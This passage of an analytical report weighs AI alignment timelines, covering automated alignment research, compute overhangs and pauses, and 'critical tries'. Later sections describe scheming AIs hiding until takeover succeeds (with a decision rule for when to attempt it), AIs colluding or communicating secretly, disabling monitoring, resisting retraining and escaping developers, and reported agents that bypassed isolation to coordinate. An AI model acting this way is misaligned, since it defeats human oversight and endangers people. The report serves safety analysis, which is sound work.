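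Researchers disagree about how much these agents need people. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The findings probably differ because people had already chosen the faults and validated the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, while the task in *Aligning Autoresearch* was to create a benchmark. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

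AI can therefore speed up the repair of a known fault much more than the discovery of an unknown one. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced a test of whether research agents can pinpoint where cheating occurred, and current agents could not do it well enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise against when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model on past generations of AI systems to predict which faults the next generation will have, so that researchers can build the tests early.

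### Mistakes that look like good research

Bootstrapping could fail even if every helper tries its best. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is judging how much people can learn about a large, dangerous model from an experiment on a small, safe one. If people train agents by approving or rejecting such judgements, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Wentworth sees the same flaw in RLHF.

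Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that a new model at first seems as likely as not to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues an aim of its own. Agents then write ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10 percent chance the assumption is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability is then

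0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

about fifty times higher, though each paper may be sound on its own terms. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

Shared blind spots weaken the case for measuring preparation in hours of labour. Ten thousand copies of one model can run ten thousand experiments, but if they share a blind spot, they are much less useful as reviewers than ten thousand people with different training would be. Using different models for research and review should help, though less if developers trained them on similar data with similar methods.

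Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on iteration to correct such errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is too strong as a claim about all alignment failures, because OpenAI discovered that its tests had missed its long-running model's misbehaviour and improved them. It is more convincing for systems capable of catastrophic harm, where agents would have to make these judgements reliably the first time. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this, neither of which is ready. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break the hard judgements into parts that people can check.

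### The parts that still take time

AI can shorten several steps of the correction cycle. It can work around the clock reading logs, searching for the cause of a fault, writing code and running short experiments. But progress slows when an experiment has to last as long as the behaviour under study.

Chen and colleagues could test so many methods because each took about half an hour to train. They expect harder faults may appear only while an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each of the 150 attempts had needed a three-day trial, five agents working in parallel would have taken 90 days instead of two. Adding agents would shorten this only insofar as later attempts did not build on earlier ones.

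For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Automated research would then speed up both kinds of work and still leave alignment further behind. One remedy they propose is a model that predicts whether a fix will work, so that researchers could run long trials only on the most promising candidates. The model would have to be accurate about faults unlike those in its training data, or researchers would discard good fixes.

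Some fixes also have to wait for a new training run. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may also gradually lose the expertise they need to spot mistakes in it. A company could keep its staff in practice by having them repeat some of the agents' work, but it would lose some of the speed it had gained.

### Software patches and vaccines

Laboratories are the easiest place to speed up correction, because most of their work happens on computers. Society's defences vary much more in how easily they can speed up. Chan and colleagues contrast cybersecurity with biology. In cybersecurity, AI can help attackers find weaknesses and defenders repair them, so both sides could move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it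 and give it to one recipient at a time.

Even the favourable case has delays. Chan and colleagues note that human procedures can slow cyber defenders, and an organisation that receives a patch in minutes may still need days to test and install it. DeepMind's plans for strengthening society's defences also combine fast and slow steps. They include tools for patching critical infrastructure quickly and the detection of new pandemics from genetic material in wastewater. AI can analyse the samples, but someone has to set up collection points and laboratories first.

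These delays also slow down some threats. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because new inventions need experiments, specialised materials and supply chains. A weapon that requires a new factory would give society more time to respond than a virus or a computer program that spreads by itself. Even a surge in defensive research might come too late if models that can help design a pathogen arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

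Laws take even longer than most physical defences. Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The shorter delay is 16 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, it will grow about sixfold in that time, or more than fortyfold if it doubles every 89 days.

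This delay shows that a law can fall further behind the technology even after legislators have agreed on it. Because the EU chose the delay, it does not show how fast a legislature could act in an emergency. AI could draft the rules and summarise the evidence in hours, but companies would still need time to comply, and courts would need time to hear disputes. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments do much of the work early by preparing emergency plans, learning to use AI safely in policymaking, and starting on legal and physical safeguards that take years to build. This would shorten the response to dangers that people can foresee. It would help less with dangers that only deployment reveals, which iterative deployment is supposed to find.

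### How fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a version of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a technology raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but might also cause serious harm, and society learns about the risk over time. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

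A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Let p be the initial probability that a technology has a hidden harm, and suppose that a harm, if there is one, appears at an average rate of λ per year. After t years without any sign of it, the probability that it exists falls to

p(t) = pe^(−λt) / (1 − p + pe^(−λt)).

If p is 20 percent and λ is 0.2, the probability is about 8 percent after five years and 3 percent after ten.

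Now suppose that any sector using the technology when the harm appears would be harmed permanently, losing as much each year as it gains from the technology. If the gain grows by g per year and society discounts the future at a rate of ρ, the present value of the total cost is 1/(ρ − g) times the current annual gain. Using the technology is worthwhile when the annual gain exceeds the expected cost, that is, when p(t)λ/(ρ − g) is below 1. The results below use a ρ of 5 percent.

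| Annual growth in the gain | Cost of the harm, in years of current gains | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 25 | No wait |
| 3 percent | 50 | 4 years |
| 4 percent | 100 | 8 years |

Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also increases the future losses from a permanent mistake relative to what society gives up by waiting another year. The calculation assumes that warning signs appear no sooner when the technology improves faster. That assumption could fail if AI helps find harms earlier, which would be easier for a software fault than for a drug's long-term effects or chatbots' influence on children.

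An advocate of iterative deployment would object that in this example society learns just by waiting, while many real harms appear only through use. This objection is fair, and it supports early use where mistakes would be small and reversible. It gives less support to rapid adoption everywhere, because people still need time to see the results before they extend the technology to riskier work. Companies may not wait that long. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the harm do not adopt at the best pace for society, and a single rule for every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this.

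## Compute overhangs and the effect of pauses

Waiting gives people time to learn about a technology, but in AI it may also make the next step larger. While a missing training method, a pause, or a limit on the size of training runs stops developers from using all the hardware, chipmakers keep producing more. Once the obstacle is gone, developers can use the accumulated chips at once, and capability rises in one large step. That step would be in line with the compute used, so it would not violate DeepMind's continuity assumption, but developers would still have no intermediate models to learn from.

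Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the AI boom as the release of an overhang. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch quickly to AI designs. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The overhang led to several years of rapid growth rather than a single leap because companies still had to make the chips and build data centres for them.

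### Larger runs, more copies and unused ability

An overhang can take three forms. A developer may have enough compute for a much larger training run, or to run many more copies of a model it has already trained. Existing models may also have abilities that people do not yet use.

A larger training run produces a more capable model, but it takes months, so the developer can test partly trained versions along the way. Developers can run more copies of a trained model without that wait. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about eight to run. If so, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The commenter added that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The chips used to train the larger model could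 therefore run three times as many copies of it.

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could have the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers by running many copies of an AI model at once. Epoch AI had earlier calculated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Human thought runs at roughly 240,000 tokens a day, but GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million on software tasks that would fill a person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, which is still ten times the number of people that frontier labs employ.

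Each copy is no more capable than the model the developer tested, but many copies can still fail in new ways. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents separate tasks and isolated them from one another, but Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. Testing a single copy could not have revealed that. Large numbers do help reveal rare faults, since one that appears once in a million working days would turn up about seven times a day among 7 million copies.

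Using more of a model's ability doesn't require new chips. Better tools or further training can improve a finished model, and people can start using it for more of their work. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of workers in the jobs most exposed to automation, such as bookkeepers. These workers gave AI three times as many of the tasks it could help with as people in less exposed jobs did, but most of its potential in their work remained unused. That potential would remain during a pause in training, so society could still change a lot while the models stayed the same.

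### How much larger the next run could be

Suppose usable compute grows by a factor of k each year and developers stop training new models for n years. The first run after the pause can then use kⁿ times as much compute as the last run before it.

The result depends heavily on the choice of k. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The average since 2022 is about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 2.6-fold figure is the best k for a pause, because it is the most recent and describes the chips that would accumulate. The fivefold figure also reflects companies' decisions to put more of their resources into each training run.

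| Length of the pause | k = 2.6 | k = 3.3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 6.8 times | 11 times | 25 times |
| 3 years | 18 times | 36 times | 125 times |
| 5 years | 119 times | 391 times | 3,125 times |

The sudden leaps in ability at GPT-3 and GPT-4 each came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute. If the compute available for training grows by a factor of k = 2.6 per year during a pause, the pause would have to last about two years and five months to allow an increase that large.

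The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the effect on learning. The best reasoning models gain about 14 points a year, and Whitfill and colleagues attributed 54 percent of the growth in METR's time horizons to computing power. If the same share applies to the index, and came from fivefold annual growth in training compute, then the step after a three-year pause would be worth

0.54 × 14 × log(17.6) / log(5) ≈ 13.5 points.

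Each record-breaking model between December 2024 and June 2026 beat its predecessor by at most 3.2 points. Without a pause, compute would have grown just as much over three years, but developers would have seen several models along the way.

The example leaves out improvements in software and increases in spending, both of which could make the step larger. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2023) assumed that chips and software would each become four times better every year and that spending on the largest run would double each year. Over three years that gives (4 × 4 × 2)³, or about a 32,000-fold increase. The assumption about chips is far too high, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 30 percent a year. Correcting it reduces the total to about 1,100-fold. This would still be an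 enormous step, but it requires software research to continue at its usual pace during the pause.

Other omitted factors make the step smaller. The largest known data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, while the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A developer would have to coordinate many sites to use most of them for one run. Larger projects also take longer to complete. Developers learn from intermediate runs too, and AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the company did a run of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

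### Building sooner to keep the overhang small

The danger of a large compute overhang can also be an argument for building AGI sooner. A 2023 OpenAI post said that many people at the company thought the safest path was to reach AGI soon and have a slow takeoff afterwards. They argued that building AGI sooner would make it easier for the companies involved to coordinate, and would leave less of a compute overhang, which would make the takeoff slower. Researchers could then work on safety by experiment, and society could adapt in smaller steps. But the post also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased training compute.

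The argument for building AGI sooner is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones and legislators can respond to what they have seen. If the takeoff would be equally slow either way, a later AGI would be safer because everyone would have more time to prepare. If building sooner gives up 24 months of preparation to make the takeoff six months longer, it is worthwhile only if a month of takeoff is worth more than four months beforehand.

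One objection is that a company can hasten AGI much more reliably than it can slow the takeoff, so it would certainly lose months of preparation before AGI in exchange for extra months later that might not come. If automated research can accelerate without more hardware, a small stock of chips might not keep the takeoff slow. AI also cannot easily speed up some of the preparation, such as passing laws or building vaccine factories.

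Another objection concerns how quickly OpenAI is buying compute. The capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Chips that a company uses immediately do not leave room for a sudden increase in the size of its training runs, but they could run copies of a future model that is good enough to do AI research. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power. If that capacity kept growing 4.6× a year and AI learned to do research two years later, companies could run about 21 times as many copies of it. This is a good reason to want automated research to arrive while chips are few,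 and also to buy chips more slowly.

A pause might also let researchers make the later step safer. Chen and colleagues' agents found their fixes on small models, and this kind of work could continue under a ban on new frontier runs. However, the faults they fixed were already familiar. Researchers could not use the pause to study faults that appear only in stronger systems, so the benefit depends on how much they can learn from existing models.

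### Whether a pause would end in a jump

AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit both ends suddenly or is circumvented, and progress then catches up with where it would have been. At one extreme, a three-year pause has no lasting effect on capability because developers return to the old trend at once. At the other, they resume at the old rate and stay three years behind. AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere between the two.

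If developers recover a share c of the growth they missed, the first run after the pause is k^(cn) times larger. With k at 2.6 and a three-year pause, that run could be about 18 times larger if developers recover all of the missed growth, but only about 4 times larger if they recover half. Full recovery is unlikely because growth depends on new models, which bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and help with research. A pause would weaken all of these effects.

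The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this to hardware. If developers could not train larger models, they would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories. Commenters replied that games and existing AI models would keep demand for chips high. One expected a ban on only the largest training runs to leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem, because almost all other research would continue. The two sides are partly discussing different pauses. A halt to all AI development would reduce demand for chips much more than a cap on the largest runs would.

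The essay also points out that an overhang reduces researchers' time with the strongest systems only if developers use it up faster than takeoff would have happened without a pause. Suppose takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause. If catching up after a three-year pause also takes two years, researchers lose no time with the strongest systems and gain three years beforehand. If it takes one year, they lose one year with the strongest systems and gain three years of preparation. Someone who opposes the pause because of the overhang then has to believe that the lost year would have been more useful than the three gained.

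Regulators could also lift a limit gradually. If developers caught up over m years after an n-year pause, the size of the largest run would grow by a factor of k^((n+m)/m) a year, where k is the ordinary annual growth factor of 2.6. After a three-year pause, it would grow 6.8-fold a year if catching up took three years, and about 4.2-fold if it took six. A gradual end avoids a single leap, but growth would still be faster than usual until developers caught up.

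A rule that stopped only deployment would instead let developers keep training and learning how to build stronger models, as AI Impacts notes, while the public gained no experience with them. When the rule ended, people outside the labs would face one large jump in capability, even though progress inside had been gradual. Safety researchers could still gain some experience with unreleased models if the companies gave them access.

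### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It looked for cases in which something outside the technology interrupted a steady trend, an important input kept improving, and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. The record had little economic value, so few people had a reason to try a jet engine earlier.

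Optical cables returned to their old trend after a slow period, but the technology itself caused the slowdown, because the next design needed three changes to work together. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, yet people drank less after the ban than before it. This is weak evidence, because AI Impacts found no comparable data on production costs. Nuclear power offers an indirect comparison. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to their 1960s level, but they do not expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

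AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Pauses also drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled staff.

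This is a reason to doubt that a jump would follow every pause, but the relevant sample is smaller than several hundred graphs suggests, because only technologies stopped by something external can test the idea. AI may also be unusual, as a commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued, because its bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this to some extent, since fast cars were almost none of the market for jet engines and the engines improved without them. A broad halt to AI would hurt the chip industry, but a narrow cap on the largest training runs would be closer to the jet engine case because the industry would keep most of its customers.

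### The shortage of compute in 2026

Few AI chips are idle at the moment. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Second Thoughts reports that even four-year-old H100s became more expensive to rent. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September both companies were looking for small data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts to use until their much larger ones were ready.

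A developer could still do a larger training run by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when around 16 million were operating worldwide. If OpenAI had obtained all of them, its compute would have risen about ninefold, which is a little over two years' growth at the present rate. But it would have had to outbid every other user, including Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the total.

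A single company has less room to enlarge its training runs. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute ran models for users and the rest went to training and experiments. Cutting off every user would therefore have raised the compute for research and training to about 1.8 times its level, but OpenAI would have lost most of its revenue. It could have enlarged one run further by stopping its experiments as well. The overhang for larger training runs thus appears modest compared with the steps a long pause might allow.

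The shortage does much less to limit the number of copies. A company can create a large automated workforce without idle hardware, because the chips now serving customers can later run a better model. It needs a model that can do the work and a reason to prioritize that work over paying customers. Despite the shortage, existing models also still have abilities that users have yet to find, though high prices may slow the search.

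How quickly a new stock could build up depends on whether companies can keep expanding. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry as a whole. Memory chips are already scarce, and Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports doubts about whether there is enough capital for every company's plans. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, judging by Anthropic's expansion. If either shortage slowed construction, k would fall, and a pause of the same length would leave a smaller step at the end. If k were 2, for example, a three-year pause would allow an eightfold increase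 instead of an 18-fold one.

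## Failures that leave no second attempt

Even if developers kept every step small and had each fix ready before the next model, there would still be a first AI system, or group of systems, strong enough to disempower humanity. If its alignment failed at that point, people might be unable to repair it. A critical try is an attempt whose failure leaves no chance to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that facing a critical try makes AI far more dangerous than ordinary engineering, however gradually developers reach that point.

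### Safe tests and dangerous systems

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument is in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argues that people can learn only from failures they survive, so developers have to experiment on systems too weak to kill everyone. The lessons must then hold under untested conditions for a system strong enough to do so.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe inputs, which are situations where an AI has no way to cause a catastrophe, from dangerous inputs, where it does. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs for as long as they like, but they cannot see how it behaves on dangerous ones without risking a catastrophe.

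Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that lessons from weaker AI systems will not apply to stronger ones. Some faults may appear only in strong systems, such as pretending to be aligned in order to deceive developers. If that fault first appears at a typical point, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear even later. Developers could try to provoke those problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the lethal ones, create realistic versions of them, and find solutions that also worked on the actual problems. And an AI cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it might succeed, so developers can only imitate that choice in a laboratory.

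He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which alignment ideas succeed, so he does not claim that alignment is impossible. He would accept an AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it did something powerful enough to prevent later disasters, and he does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety. He expects capabilities to rise quickly, but the argument about critical tries does not depend on that.

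### Two space probes and a line of forts

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument and illustrated it with historical failures in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test on the ground, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Yudkowsky argues that this knowledge got the mission close to success but could not make up for the difference between a test chamber and 11 months in space.

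Another of his cases is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to receive software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates. An AI that disabled its own monitoring or resisted retraining would be a similar case, because the fault would affect the means of correcting it.

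Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give France time to move troops into position. In 1940 the Germans crossed quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky points out that the invasion was physically continuous, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

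The Maginot case shows that continuous change can be too fast, but it doesn't show that gradual change wouldn't help. One commenter noted that fortifications take far longer to build than an army takes to invade. But an AI takeoff might last long enough for governments to intervene partway through, for example by banning the training of frontier models. Another commenter used control theory to describe the cases, saying that a system is lost when it goes off course faster than its controller can correct it. In this report's terms, the gain per correction cycle was too large for France.

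The loss of the Mars Observer supports Yudkowsky's argument better. Nobody detected the leak, so a slower flight would not have helped and might have let more vapour collect.

Commenters also disputed the history. One wrote that the Maginot Line was meant to push any German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it in a single decisive battle. The line largely did this, but France lost the battle. France also suffered fewer than half as many casualties as in the First World War. The commenter did not think this fatally damaged Yudkowsky's argument, and France did lose the war. But the failure was partly foreseeable, since Yudkowsky himself notes that the French ignored war games in which Germany came through the Ardennes. A commenter also argued that more care before sending the update could have saved Viking 1. In both cases, people could have learned more before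 the critical try than they did.

The cases are also weak evidence of how often critical tries fail, because Yudkowsky chose failures. One commenter pointed out that Germany's plan worked even though it was also a single gamble.

### Learning something and learning enough

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, collects replies to Yudkowsky's argument. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden, explosive takeoff.) In one reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

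The philosopher Will MacAskill quotes this distinction and adds that people need not align a strong superintelligence by themselves, because with bootstrapping, weaker systems would help them.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies the second claim. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, as NASA did from earlier probes, but doubts that they will learn enough. A commenter who defended him compared the question to an artist's question about whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the artist that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer it.

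That is a fair reply to some critics, but Yudkowsky still has the same burden of proof. He argues that a superintelligence with real power would differ from today's test systems more than space differs from a test chamber, partly because AI developers understand their models much less well than NASA understood space. This is a reason to expect lessons from testing to transfer poorly, but it does not show how much would carry over or how much is needed.

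Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, made this objection in a comment. In his view, each level of AI capability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, and preparing with weaker AI can substantially reduce that risk. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. Slower progress directly increases only the time, though smaller steps should also make successive systems more similar.

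Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get difficult engineering right on the first safety-critical attempt, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in similar enough conditions where less is at stake. A critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, since it might contain poison, but nobody worries about it because the chance is tiny.

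Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that whether a try counts as a "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit faces many new conditions, while a space capsule identical to ten successful ones faces almost none. Small satellites called cubesats show the effect of repetition. According to another commenter, about half of those launched up to around 2009 either never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent, mostly because companies launched many copies of the same satellite and newcomers could buy parts that had already flown.

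### Small steps can mean more critical tries

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any of them could be misaligned. If each of two independent tries has a one in three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56 percent. He thinks competition and poor understanding of AI make failure more likely, and guesses that developers who race ahead on current plans have roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of failure.

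Gradual progress can therefore increase the total risk. Suppose one leap to superintelligence carries a 50 percent risk, and developers divide it into ten equal steps, all of them critical. The total risk then depends on how quickly the risk of each step falls as the steps get smaller.

| How risk changes with the size of a step | Risk of each small step | Risk over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of its size | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
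| In proportion to its size | 5 percent | 40 percent |
| With the square root of its size | 16 percent | 82 percent |

The first row might describe faults that arise only when a lot changes at once. The last row might describe a company that risks being careless whenever it hands power to a new system, no matter how similar that system is to the old one. The example treats the steps as independent, although success on one would probably be some evidence about the next.

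If critical tries continued indefinitely, the risk per try would also have to fall fast enough. With a risk of 1/(n + 1) on the nth try, the chance of surviving N tries is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. With a risk of 1/(n + 1)², the chance never falls below one half.

Marks and Kokotajlo expect the series to end once AI systems can keep their successors aligned. Yudkowsky agrees that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence could easily align the next system, but he doubts that the first AIs to match human geniuses would reach that level.

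### Whether any AI has to be able to take over

A critical try of this kind arises only if AI systems could disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage, and he distinguishes four forms of it in a separate essay.

| Form of advantage | How humanity could lose control | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from other AIs | Keeping everyone else strong enough to stop any single AI |
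| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over together | Blocking secret communication, and relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Defences that can handle many failures at once |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

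Distributing power would do the most to prevent a unilateral advantage. If many groups have AI of similar strength and good defences, a single system that turns against people will probably meet enough resistance to fail. Gradual progress helps because it makes one developer's latest system less likely to be far ahead of everyone else's. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI could ever take over.

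However, much of the resistance would probably come from other AIs. A company might need AI to detect a superhuman hacker, or to monitor an assistant whose work people could not follow. The AIs that prevent a unilateral advantage could then take over if they acted together. Yudkowsky expects several superintelligences to make a deal that leaves humans out. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

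People could delay this by using defences that are not AI agents and by restricting how agents communicate. Restricting communication may be difficult, since OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another before the attack on Hugging Face and they still found a way to coordinate.

Blocking communication between AIs would not prevent correlated failures. A war or natural disaster might give many AIs a better chance to seize power, and one AI's visible attempt might prompt others to join in. Copies of the same model might respond in the same way because they share a fault. If two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, a developer with an eight-week correction cycle could fix the first problem before the second arises, but not if the escapes are a few days apart. Fast correction could therefore do most to prevent long-term correlation, in which related failures occur months apart.

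### Good behaviour from a system that is waiting

An AI that wants power and understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak or believes that people are watching. Aligned and misaligned systems would then act alike in the conditions that developers can test. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* described how this could bring a gradual process to an abrupt end. Each new version behaves well, so its developers conclude that their training works. But the models have been scheming for several generations, and eventually one is strong enough to succeed, though its aims need not have changed.

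A simple decision rule shows why smaller steps might not help. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over, and let w be the value it places on continuing to behave, as a fraction of the value of success. If it expects to gain nothing from a failed attempt, it tries when

p > w.

If w were 0.5, an AI would make no attempt while p rose from 1 to 50 percent. If its estimate was accurate, its first attempt would have a better than even chance of success. Deploying more intermediate models would give no earlier warning.

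Under the same rule, developers might get a warning from an AI that expected to be retrained or replaced soon, because it might have little to lose. If w were 0.05, the AI would make an attempt even when its chance of success was just over 5 percent, and about 19 in 20 such attempts would fail. Carlsmith notes that scheming AIs might also be too incompetent to stay hidden, or might reveal themselves because people have given them an incentive to.

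A warning would help only if people acted on it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay feared that companies would treat failed takeovers as security breaches and improve security without fixing the models' aims. Kokotajlo reported that in several war games at his organisation, the AIs asked to slow down because they could not reliably align the next generation, and the chief executives overruled them for fear of competitors.

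How much good behaviour tells developers depends on how often a schemer would slip. Suppose there is initially a 20 percent chance that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer has a probability ε of giving itself away in any one test. If the model passes n independent tests, the chance that it is a schemer falls to

0.2(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.8 + 0.2(1 − ε)ⁿ].

| Chance that a schemer slips in one test | Chance that the model is a schemer after it passes 1,000 tests |
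|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 0.001 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 percent |
| Zero | 20 percent |

Barak argues that an AI that still makes mistakes elsewhere is unlikely to be perfect at hiding, which means ε would be fairly high in some generation. In that case, gradual progress would help by making developers more likely to build and study such a generation. But a thousand similar tests are not independent, because an AI that recognises one as a test may recognise them all.

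Developers could also stage a fake opportunity to take over and see whether the AI accepts it. If the AI reliably believed the opportunity was real, this would come close to solving the problem. Carlsmith doubts that developers can count on this, because an AI smarter than they are might notice the deception. Interpretability might help by showing what the AI believes, or even by letting researchers change those beliefs directly.

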